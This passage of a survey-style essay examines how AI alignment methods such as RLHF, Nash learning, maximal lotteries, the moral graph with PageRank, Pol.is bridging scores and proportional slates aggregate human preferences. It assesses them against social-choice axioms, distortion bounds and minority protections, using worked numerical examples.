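Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test such models against two conditions. The first is weak Pareto, which they call Pareto optimality. The second is pairwise majority consistency, which requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking the model can produce, the model produces it.

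Their theorem covers methods that minimise a loss, a penalty that depends on how far the rejected reply outscores the chosen one. A method violates both conditions for some sets of replies and people if its loss never falls as this gap grows and rises at a steady or increasing rate, as in Bradley–Terry fitting. The same holds for any strictly convex loss, meaning one whose slope always increases. The theorem's only other requirement is that the loss can be lower than its value when the two scores are equal. Nasipuri and colleagues found a wrong number in the proof but confirm that the result stands once it is corrected.

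A model fitted to people's choices can reverse a unanimous choice. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains this with a single person and three replies. In the version below, the person gives the two features weights of 0.1 and 1, and the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1.

| Reply | Features | Person's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
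| a | 1, 0 | 0.1 | About 1 |
| b | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01, 0.01 | 0.009 | About −0.01 |

Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the other replies almost entirely in the first feature. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on that feature, and c ranks below b even though the only person who compared them prefers c. That comparison has little effect because b and c are so similar. Real training may not limit the weights explicitly, but disagreement between people limits them in much the same way, because large weights make the model predict somebody's preference wrongly with high confidence.

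Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both conditions can still fail when the score is a more flexible function, a polynomial of any fixed degree. Weak Pareto can also fail for neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two.

Changing the data is more promising. If the differences between compared replies all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, a linear model satisfies weak Pareto under mild assumptions. It still does not satisfy majority consistency, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this property is always desirable. With two opposed camps, majority consistency would require the model to switch entirely from one side to the other as support passed 50%.

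Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It considers only rankings that the model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the replies that can come first in these rankings, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The rule satisfies weak Pareto and majority consistency. It also puts any reply that most people rank first at the top, and a winning reply never loses because someone moves it up their list. These guarantees assume that the model could produce each person's own ranking, which may not hold for real people.

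Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They add a separate correction to each reply's score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the conditions. These corrections cannot be applied to new replies, so a second version also penalises comparisons that the formula gets wrong without corrections. On a dataset of real preferences, the resulting linear model had 16% fewer violations than the usual Bradley–Terry fit.

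When majority preferences form a cycle, their method drops enough of those preferences to break the cycle but never drops a unanimous one. This is always possible when each person ranks every reply, but it can be impossible in MGE, where separate panels can produce a cycle made up entirely of unanimous upgrades.

PageRank gives every value its own score, so the moral graph avoids these failures when ranking values. They can return when developers train a model on the winning values, because a reward model that judges how well replies follow a values card also has to generalise to new replies. Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, and in their setting a reply can score lower than another even if it is better by every principle. A developer who trained on several winning values at once could run into the same problem.

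### Choosing by lottery

All the rules so far give each option a score or a place in a ranking, so they must break a cycle somewhere or declare a tie. A maximal lottery instead gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other lottery beats it. If one option is drawn from the maximal lottery and another from any other lottery, people on average prefer the first option at least as often as the second.

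In the earlier example, 15 people judged each of four upgrades. B beat A by 13 votes, C beat B by nine, A beat C by three, and A beat D by 15. If the missing comparisons are counted as ties, the maximal lottery is as follows.

| Value | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 36% |
| B | 12% |
| C | 52% |
| D | 0% |

A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A, so always choosing any one of them would lose to another. Choosing among them at random, with suitable probabilities, at least ties with every alternative. PageRank selected A after the organisers deleted the cycle, while ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule selected C.

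If one option beats all the others, the lottery gives it 100% probability, so blue wins in the colour example. The lottery also satisfies weak Pareto. If everyone prefers x to y, then y gets no probability, because x beats y and does at least as well as y against every other option.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as independent of irrelevant alternatives in a probabilistic sense. Removing an option that has no chance of winning changes nothing, so green cannot affect the choice between red and blue. But the split of probability between two options can still depend on a third. Without C, B would beat A by 14 votes to one and receive 100% of the probability instead of 12%. Exact copies of an option do no harm, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery no matter how similar they are.

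*Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, by Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), applies this idea to language models. Developers train a preference model to predict what share of people would prefer each of two replies. They treat the choice of replies as a game between two language models and look for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. For a single message with a fixed list of replies and no penalty for changing the model, this equilibrium is exactly a maximal lottery. In practice, developers approximate it by training the model against opponents based on its own earlier versions.

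Munos and colleagues compare RLHF and Nash learning in a population of three groups, each of which cares about only one pair of replies. The first group prefers reply 2 to reply 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, RLHF without a penalty always gives reply 1. Nash learning gives replies 1 and 2 with probability 34% each and reply 3 with probability 32%. If the first group became slightly larger than the others, RLHF would always give reply 2, but the Nash probabilities would barely change.

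Whether a moral graph should use a lottery depends on why it has a cycle. With a lottery, two parents who ask the same question might receive advice based on different values, which is hard to justify if one value is wiser and the evidence favours it. If the cycle comes from a conflict between groups, randomising at least avoids presenting one group's value as the wisest. But the lottery does not protect against a united majority, because it always selects that majority's favourite.

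### Welfare lost by seeing only comparisons

These rules can also be judged by how well off they leave people. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could give people to the average utility they get from the trained model. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average, and a distortion of 2 means people may get only half of it.

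They assume that each person's utility from a reply lies between 0 and 1, and that person i picks x over y with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))))

The parameter β controls how reliably people pick the reply that is better for them. Averaging utilities requires a common scale, which the developers never observe. The analysis uses that scale only to measure how much the developers lose by working from comparisons.

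Some loss of average utility is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5 and about 20% of people get a utility of 1 from reply a and 0 from every other reply. The remaining 80% get 0 from a and 0.1 from every other reply. The first group almost always picks a, and the second picks it about 38% of the time, so a wins half of its comparisons overall. The other replies also win half of theirs. The data look the same as if everyone were indifferent, even though a gives an average utility of 0.2 and the other replies give 0.08. If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can identify a from the data, and with many replies it will probably choose another.

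Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes one comparison and there are many replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

With more comparisons per person, the same limit applies to any rule that rarely selects a reply that loses to all the others. Nash learning achieves a distortion of exactly D. Without a penalty for changing the model, RLHF's distortion is at most D², and for large β it is at least about β, which is about twice D.

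| β | Chance of picking the better reply when utilities differ by 1 | Best possible guarantee, which Nash learning achieves | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The gap between Nash learning and RLHF widens when developers keep the trained model close to its starting behaviour, as they normally do. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best model within the same distance of the starting model, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. If developers choose the two replies in each pair in a correlated way, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit.

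The example behind this result has three replies, a, b and c. People mostly compare a with c or b with c, and rarely a with b. Most people like c best, get a little from a and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. That minority can give b a slightly better record against c than a has, and therefore a higher score. This is harmless if the model can learn to give c, but if c was very unlikely at the start, the penalty keeps it unlikely, and RLHF puts almost all the probability on b, although a is far better for most people.

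No such bound exists for the moral graph, because it does not define welfare. Wisdom judgments don't measure how much anyone would gain from a model that followed the new value, so neither average in the ratio is defined. Edelman and colleagues may not consider this a flaw, since they doubt that satisfying preferences is the right goal.

Researchers could link wisdom judgments to utility by assuming that people are more likely to call a change wise when the new value would benefit users more. Even then, PageRank's distortion would have no finite bound if some comparisons were missing. Suppose a model that follows value A gives everyone a utility of 0, B gives 0.01, and C and H each give 1. With enough judges, participants accept upgrades from A to B, from B to C and from B to H. B wins with a score of 1.85, against 1.79 each for C and H, because PageRank divides B's support between them.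 The distortion is 100, and it grows without limit as B's utility approaches 0. The bounds for RLHF and Nash learning, by contrast, assume that every pair has some chance of being compared.

Asking each person for slightly more information could reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one, but that two per person can, under some conditions, reveal the population's mix of preferences. MGE already collects three judgments from each participant, but its aggregation rule does not use the fact that they came from the same person.

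### What people are voting on

Comparing rules also requires deciding what the options are. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that people are really choosing among the effects a system will have. They describe each decision by its features, which for a system that allocates kidneys might include years of life gained. They then summarise the system by its impact, which is how much of each feature its decisions deliver on average compared with choosing at random.

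If each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features, their welfare is the same weighted sum of the system's impact on those features. The possible impacts form a convex set, so finding the one with the highest total welfare is a standard optimisation problem. Developers can add limits, such as a maximum harm to any person or group. This approach depends on a fixed set of features capturing what people care about.

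Wojtowicz and colleagues also study two rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. One takes a separate vote on each decision the system will face, and the other follows the preferences of a randomly chosen person. Both are unanimous, meaning that if everyone has identical preferences, the rule produces the best outcome by those preferences.

This kind of unanimity is weaker than weak Pareto. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on three decisions, and each cares about a different one ten times as much as about either of the others. Each loses that vote two to one and wins the other two, for a total of 1 + 1 − 10 = −8. Reversing all three decisions would give each of them +8, so everyone prefers the opposite outcome.

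A moral graph selects a winning value separately in each context, so a problem like Anscombe's paradox, in which most voters are on the losing side of most issues, can arise. MGE would not detect it, because it does not record how much each context matters to people. MGE also lacks one protection against strategic behaviour. Participants voting on individual decisions can't add options, but in MGE they can raise a value's score by submitting worse versions of it.

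### The rules side by side

The table compares the main rules. The row for leximax Copeland assumes that the reward model could produce each person's ranking. Copies can affect this rule because it counts victories, and a copy of a losing reply gives an extra victory to every reply that beats it.

| Rule | What people submit | What comes out | Weak Pareto | Independence | Cycles | Copied options |
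|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, any scores possible (Borda) | Choices between two replies | A score for each reply | Yes, with complete comparisons | No | Scores ignore the cycle and may tie | Can change the winner |
| RLHF, restricted reward model | Choices between two replies | A formula that scores any reply | Can fail | No | Scores ignore the cycle and may tie | Can change the winner |
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality | Rankings, or enough comparisons to estimate majorities and unanimous pairs | A ranking the reward model can produce | Yes | No | Counts victories and breaks ties | Can change the winner |
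| Maximal lottery (Nash learning without a penalty) | Choices between two replies | A probability for each reply | Yes | Only in a weaker, probabilistic sense | Randomises | Exact copies do no harm, but near-copies can |
| Moral graph with PageRank | Judgments about which of two values is wiser in a context | A score for each value in each context | Only with full rankings and no removed upgrades | No | Organisers removed the cycle in the 2023 study | Software merges copies, but any it misses can change the winner |

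Maximal lotteries do better on these conditions than the moral graph's current rule. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) suggests another test: splitting the voters randomly into halves and preferring the rule whose results differ least between them.

The other rules in the table rank replies, while the moral graph ranks values, so the table can't show which method would produce the better model. Weak Pareto, for example, applies to values in the last row and to replies in the others. Everyone might prefer a reply that flatters them and also agree that a value which rules out flattery is wiser. RLHF with complete comparisons would then favour the flattering reply, while training on a moral graph could teach the model to avoid it, and both results would be consistent with a unanimous judgment.

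Agreement about values also does not guarantee agreement about replies, or vice versa. Parents who disagree about discipline and curiosity might all like a reply that suggests a short homework routine followed by a trip to the planetarium, while parents who agree that curiosity is wiser might reject every reply the model bases on it. Halpern and colleagues stress that the trained language model's behavior is what finally matters, and that a reward model's good properties may not carry over to it. The good properties of a ranking of values may not carry over either.

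Researchers could test the effect of the question people answer separately from the effect of the rule used to combine their answers. They could collect both wisdom judgments and preferences between replies from the same people, apply PageRank and maximal lotteries to each, and train four models, one for each combination. Other people would then judge the models' replies without knowing which model wrote them. If the models based on wisdom judgments did better under both rules, the improvement would be due to the question. If the models trained with PageRank did worse with both questions, the organisers could keep the interviews and stories and replace the rule.

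## Comparison with methods that seek common ground or represent minorities

Most voting rules proposed for training on preferences ignore which group a voter belongs to, so a united majority can win every contest. Bridging methods try to prevent this by looking for statements that opposing groups all support. Proportional methods instead choose several statements, so that each large group has at least one it likes.

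### Scoring statements by support across groups

Pol.is is an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. Its software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into opinion groups. Each statement s gets a score called group-aware consensus, the product of its support in every group:

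GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Each factor is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. In the next table, group 1 has 70 people and group 2 has 30.

| Statement | Agree in group 1 | Agree in group 2 | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 40% | 78.5% | 0.38 |
| Q | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |

P has more supporters, but Q scores higher because neither group rejects it. Such scores rest on the idea that an opinion represents the public if people in distinct groups are likely to approve of it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the "bridging hypothesis."

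*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) used this score to choose principles for a chatbot. The 1,002 American participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and moderation reduced the list to 275 statements. The software sorted the participants into two opinion groups. The researchers then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 85% support in both groups would have just missed it.

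Pol.is avoids one difficulty of Arrow's theorem because people vote on each statement separately instead of ranking them. If the groups were fixed, a statement's score would depend only on the votes about it, which would satisfy independence, but the software forms the groups from votes on all the statements. Suppose statement A has 90% support in the first group and 60% in the second, while statement B has 72% in both. The score multiplies the support in each group, so A wins by 0.54 to 0.52. If the software splits the second group into two that vote alike, B wins by 0.37 to 0.32, although nobody has changed a vote.

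*Community by Design* (2025) calls the product formula "largely ad hoc" and contrasts it with Community Notes, Twitter's system for attaching user-written notes to posts. Community Notes estimates where each rater and note stands on a political spectrum and then removes the effect of partisanship. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) measures consensus by a statement's support in the political group that likes it least. Splitting a group into parts that vote alike does not affect this measure.

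Under either measure, a minority that the software recognises as a group can block a statement but cannot force one in. If 60 people support a statement that the other 40 reject, and the 40 support its opposite, both statements score zero and neither becomes a principle, though the chatbot still has to answer questions on the subject. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose principles independently of one another and left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

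### Bridging without a bridging formula

The Meaning Alignment Institute calls its moral graph "a bridging result, but without any bridging math". The result is bridging because Republicans and Democrats in some cases accepted the same third value as wiser, although the institute's test for upgrades did not use party affiliation.

There is some mathematical support for this approach. If a share t of the people judging an upgrade accept it, and a group makes up a share g of those people, then the share of the group that accepts it is at least

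1 − (1 − t)/g

Suppose 90% of the judges accept an upgrade and 40% are Republicans. Even if every objector is a Republican, 75% of the Republicans accept it. Near-unanimity therefore guarantees broad support in both parties, but a bare majority doesn't, because even at 60% acceptance every Republican could be an objector. At 90% acceptance, a group that makes up a tenth of the judges could still reject the upgrade unanimously.

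To check its claim, the institute searched its data for cases in which a Republican voted for value A, a Democrat voted for value B, and each judged value C wiser than the one they had voted for. The search shows that such cases exist, but not that they are typical. If 150 of the 500 participants were Republicans and 150 were Democrats, there would be 22,500 pairs with one member from each party. Even if only one pair in a thousand fitted the pattern, the search would find about 22.

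The pattern is also weaker than it sounds. Each participant chose from six cards selected for similarity to their own value, so the Republican and the Democrat may have voted for different cards because they saw different cards, not because they disagreed politically. The Republican may also never have compared C with B, the Democrat's value.

A better check would be to count how many Republicans and Democrats accepted each upgrade. The institute recorded party affiliation, so this would require no new interviews. The figures for single upgrades would be unreliable, but all the judgments together could show whether the parties generally agree on the direction of upgrades.

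### What the surveys measured

Klingefjord and colleagues compared MGE with two Pol.is discussions, each with a representative sample of 300 Americans. One repeated Anthropic's request for chatbot rules. The other asked how ChatGPT should answer the Christian girl considering an abortion, and began with 25 comments taken from participants' first replies in the MGE interviews. Participants then rated statements about the process on a five-point scale, with four or five counting as agreement. MGE scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. In the MGE study, 89.1% of participants felt well represented.

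The second control is useful because it keeps the subject the same. But MGE participants received a card based on an interview about their own values, whereas Pol.is users mostly vote on other people's statements. People might prefer the interview regardless of how the organisers combine the answers.

The Pol.is studies have no equivalent to the finding that 89% of participants considered their value's position fair. Klingefjord and colleagues describe this result in three ways. In the main text, participants saw their own value with one neighbour that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and said whether the position was fair. According to the abstract, participants thought the final graph was fair. According to an appendix, people with a less wise value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. These are different opinions, because someone can accept that a vote was fair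 and still prefer the losing option, and a neighbouring value may be several steps below the winner.

If the main text describes the question accurately, the result cannot support PageRank over any other ranking method. The neighbours come from the upgrades, so participants would have seen the same three cards if the organisers had ranked the values by counting the cards below each one. To test the ranking, the organisers could show some participants the PageRank winner and others the winner under a different rule, or swap the two neighbours for some participants. If 85% still called the position fair after the swap, the answers would mostly reflect goodwill towards the process.

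An average can also hide an unhappy minority. If all 500 participants answered, about 55 did not call their value's position fair, and they could include every member of a religious minority of 50. The institute broke down several other answers by party and found that Republicans were especially likely to trust the process. That is encouraging about the largest political divide, but separate figures would be needed to tell whether smaller groups were also satisfied.

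Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because people may reject a model if they distrust how developers chose its values. However, the participants had not used a model trained on the graph, and the institute expects satisfaction to fall once graphs have consequences that some people dislike. Huang and colleagues did train a model on their public principles. It showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories they tested, and performed about equally well in language and mathematics. But its answers to political survey questions matched those of every US political group slightly less closely, which the researchers attribute to its refusing more often to give an opinion. A model trained on principles the public approves of therefore won't necessarily express the public's opinions.

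### A statement for every large group

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) choose a slate of k statements and match each person to one of them, instead of seeking a single statement that everyone supports. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) notes that such slates can offer guarantees to minorities without requiring common ground within each statement.

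The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people, uᵢ(α) how well statement α captures person i's view, and ω(i) the statement on the slate matched to that person. Each statement must be matched to n/k people, rounded up or down. The slate meets the guarantee if such a matching exists for which no group S, statement α and level θ satisfy all three of these conditions:

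- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S

With 100 people and five statements, whenever 20 people would all rate the same statement at least 8 out of 10, at least one of them is therefore matched to a statement they rate 8 or higher. The rival statement α can be any possible statement, including one that nobody has written.

A simple procedure achieves this. It finds the group of 20 people and the statement for which the group's lowest rating is as high as possible, matches the group to that statement, and repeats with everyone who remains. To see why this works, suppose 20 people all rate some statement at least 8, but each was matched to a statement they rate below 8. When the first of them was matched, all 20 were still available, so the procedure could have achieved a lowest rating of at least 8. Everyone matched in that round must therefore have rated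 their statement at least 8, including that first person, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof requires finding the best statement among all possible ones and knowing how each person would rate it. Fish and colleagues use a language model for both tasks. In their trial, 100 US residents described their views on abortion policy, and the model condensed these into five statements. The researchers then matched the statements to equal groups in a new sample of 100 people. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. This is strong evidence that a few statements can cover most opinions on a divisive subject, but it doesn't show that one model could act on all five.

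Fish and colleagues chose to give each person a claim to one good statement rather than to average satisfaction with the whole slate. They found that the alternative would favour vague, inoffensive statements. Klingefjord and colleagues make the same complaint about bridging.

### Two branches with no upgrade between them

Suppose 60 people in one context hold values in a secular branch, 40 hold values in a religious branch, and no upgrade connects the branches. Each person likes every value in their own branch and none in the other. Balanced justified representation then requires a slate of five to contain three secular values and two religious ones. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, explains that without the requirement of equal-sized matches, one statement from each side would be enough. That slate would give both opinions equal space regardless of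 how many people held each.

The moral graph selects one value. Suppose the secular participants' cards merge into a winner with two lesser values below it, and the religious participants' cards merge into a winner with four. Under PageRank, the secular value scores 2.70 and the religious value scores 4.40, so the religious value wins even though its branch has fewer people. The number of cards decides the winner here, and the secular value would win if the numbers were reversed. The losing branch has no influence on a model trained only on the winning value.

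No method that picks a single value can protect the 40 people as a slate does. When k is 1, a group has a claim only if it includes all 100 people, so the guarantee becomes a condition similar to weak Pareto. The organisers could keep the best value from each branch, since both are undominated, but they would then also have to keep a value that one person held and nobody had compared with any other. Under a slate, only groups above a stated size have a claim.

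The Meaning Alignment Institute had a different reason to expect minorities to do well. In a footnote to its August 2023 design, it suggested that minorities have unusual insight into situations that involve them, and that others would recognise this insight on a well-written card. For example, many people might see that a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner has a wiser value for advising patients. The institute was not certain of this, and its argument works only when outsiders can recognise the insight. A secular participant, for instance, may understand a card about prayer and still not consider it an improvement.

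Klingefjord and colleagues leave contested pairs to the model's discretion, but omitting an upgrade between two values does not remove them from the ranking. If participants split evenly over X and Y, and X has one value below it while Y has two, PageRank still ranks Y above X, 2.70 to 1.85. A model trained on the top value then has no discretion. If the developers instead leave the choice open, the model will probably follow habits from its earlier training, which the participants did not choose.

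Defenders of the moral graph can reply that a representative slate does not settle the conflict either. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a set of values cards is not enough to train a model, because it does not determine which value should take priority. If the girl in the abortion scenario asks what she should do, five proportionally representative statements do not determine the answer. The model could list all five, but participants in the 2023 study judged it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints.

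This is a good objection to using a slate alone. Fish and colleagues designed theirs to summarise opinion, and a summary can be accurate without giving guidance on what to do. The objection is less convincing as a defence of PageRank, which settles the conflict between the branches without any judgment about which is wiser. The two methods could work together, with upgrades improving the values within each branch and a proportional rule deciding which branches the developers must take into account. The developers would still need a way to write one reply from several values, but they could not ignore 40 people just for having written fewer cards.

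### Compromises, separate agreements and vetoes

Some researchers treat a person's whole set of priorities as the thing to combine. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, describe a family of rules that choose the value system closest to everyone's own:

minimise (Σ dᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here dᵢ is the distance from person i's value system to the collective one, and p controls how much large distances matter, and therefore how far a small group can move the result. Suppose 60 people want a model to give religious considerations a weight of 0 and 40 want a weight of 1. With p = 1 the result is 0, so the minority has no effect. With p = 2 it is 0.4. As p increases, the result approaches 0.5, and it would even if only one person in 100 wanted a weight of 1.

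A compromise of 0.4 might also satisfy nobody. Abia Alonso and colleagues warn that when people interpret a value in opposite ways, combining their interpretations may produce one that nobody holds. They suggest either grouping people first and producing several results, or dividing the value itself. For example, "security" could become "personal security" for people who want to own guns and "public security" for people who want to restrict them. Values cards already make such distinctions.

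*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) develops the first suggestion. Each person states how far they are willing to move from their own value system. An algorithm then links people with similar systems, gradually moves them towards agreement, and cuts a link when an agreement would take someone past their limit. On data from a public consultation and the European Values Study, the resulting agreements were considerably closer to people's own values than those produced by existing methods. Some improvement is expected, because allowing more agreements makes it easier to stay close to everyone, and a separate agreement for each person would be closest of all. In the paper's example, four friends are deciding whether to travel by private car or by car sharing. If they form two groups with different agreements, they still have to decide whether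 to travel together.

A minority may care more about stopping a value it finds intolerable than about having its own chosen. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options society should consent to, when any number may pass. Each person ranks the options and says which are acceptable. The paper gives three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

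The disapproval veto core is a rule for protecting minorities. It lets a group S, out of n people, block option c if nobody in S finds c acceptable and everyone in S prefers more than a share 1 − |S|/n of all the options to c. Suppose 60 people rank ten values from 1 to 10, the other 40 rank them in the opposite order, and each group finds the five values it ranks lowest unacceptable.

| Values | Majority's ranks | Minority's ranks | Result |
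|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 1 to 3 | 8 to 10 | Minority blocks them |
| Next two | 4 and 5 | 6 and 7 | Both pass |
| Last five | 6 to 10 | 1 to 5 | Majority blocks them |

The majority loses its three favourites, and the two remaining values are ones it accepts and the minority dislikes only moderately. A group of ten people could not block any value here, because even its last choice has only nine of the ten values above it, and the rule requires more than 90%. Dong and colleagues also propose a version in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of that option. In tests on five datasets, including elections and ethical evaluations of AI, rules that did not guarantee one of the three principles also violated it in practice.

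The minority veto in the 2023 test for upgrades is weaker, because it applies to comparisons and not to values. If a minority blocks the upgrade from Y to X, X remains in the graph and can still win through other upgrades. To give minorities a veto over values, the organisers would have to ask people, including those outside the branch, whether it would be unacceptable for a model to follow a given value in a given context.

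### Whether one model can satisfy opposed groups

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that no single model can satisfy groups with conflicting moral judgments. Each group either accepts or rejects each action in a given context, and a model is universally aligned if it takes only actions that all groups accept. Habib and colleagues conclude that universal alignment is impossible if each group is consistent, at least two groups disagree about some action, and the model cannot escape the problem by refusing to act.

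The conclusion follows only if no reply is acceptable to everyone. Disagreement about one action is not enough. Suppose secular participants accept replies 1 and 3, and religious participants accept replies 2 and 3. The groups disagree about replies 1 and 2, but a model that always gives reply 3 satisfies both.

Habib and colleagues make such an assumption in a second result, where each group accepts only its own favourite action. If the model chooses among the favourites at random with equal probability, every group sometimes gets a reply it rejects. A milder version lets each group give its favourite a score of 1 and all the others a low score ε, and requires an average of at least τ. With N groups, the equal lottery fails every one of them when

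N > (1 − ε)/(τ − ε)

If ε is 0.2 and τ is 0.6, the limit is 2. With three groups, each gets an average of about 0.47, so all three are dissatisfied. Always choosing one group's favourite would satisfy that group but leave the other two with 0.2, so fairness between groups can lower the number who are satisfied.

The case for the moral graph is that a value or reply acceptable to both sides exists more often than people think. The agreement on "Faith-anchored personal growth" is not enough to show this, because it came from within the religious branch. Researchers could test the claim by writing replies based on the winning values and asking members of each group which ones they would accept. If most contexts had at least one reply that nearly everyone accepted, the impossibility argument would rarely matter in practice. If many contexts had no such reply, developers would have to choose between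 a single model that some groups reject and different models for different groups.
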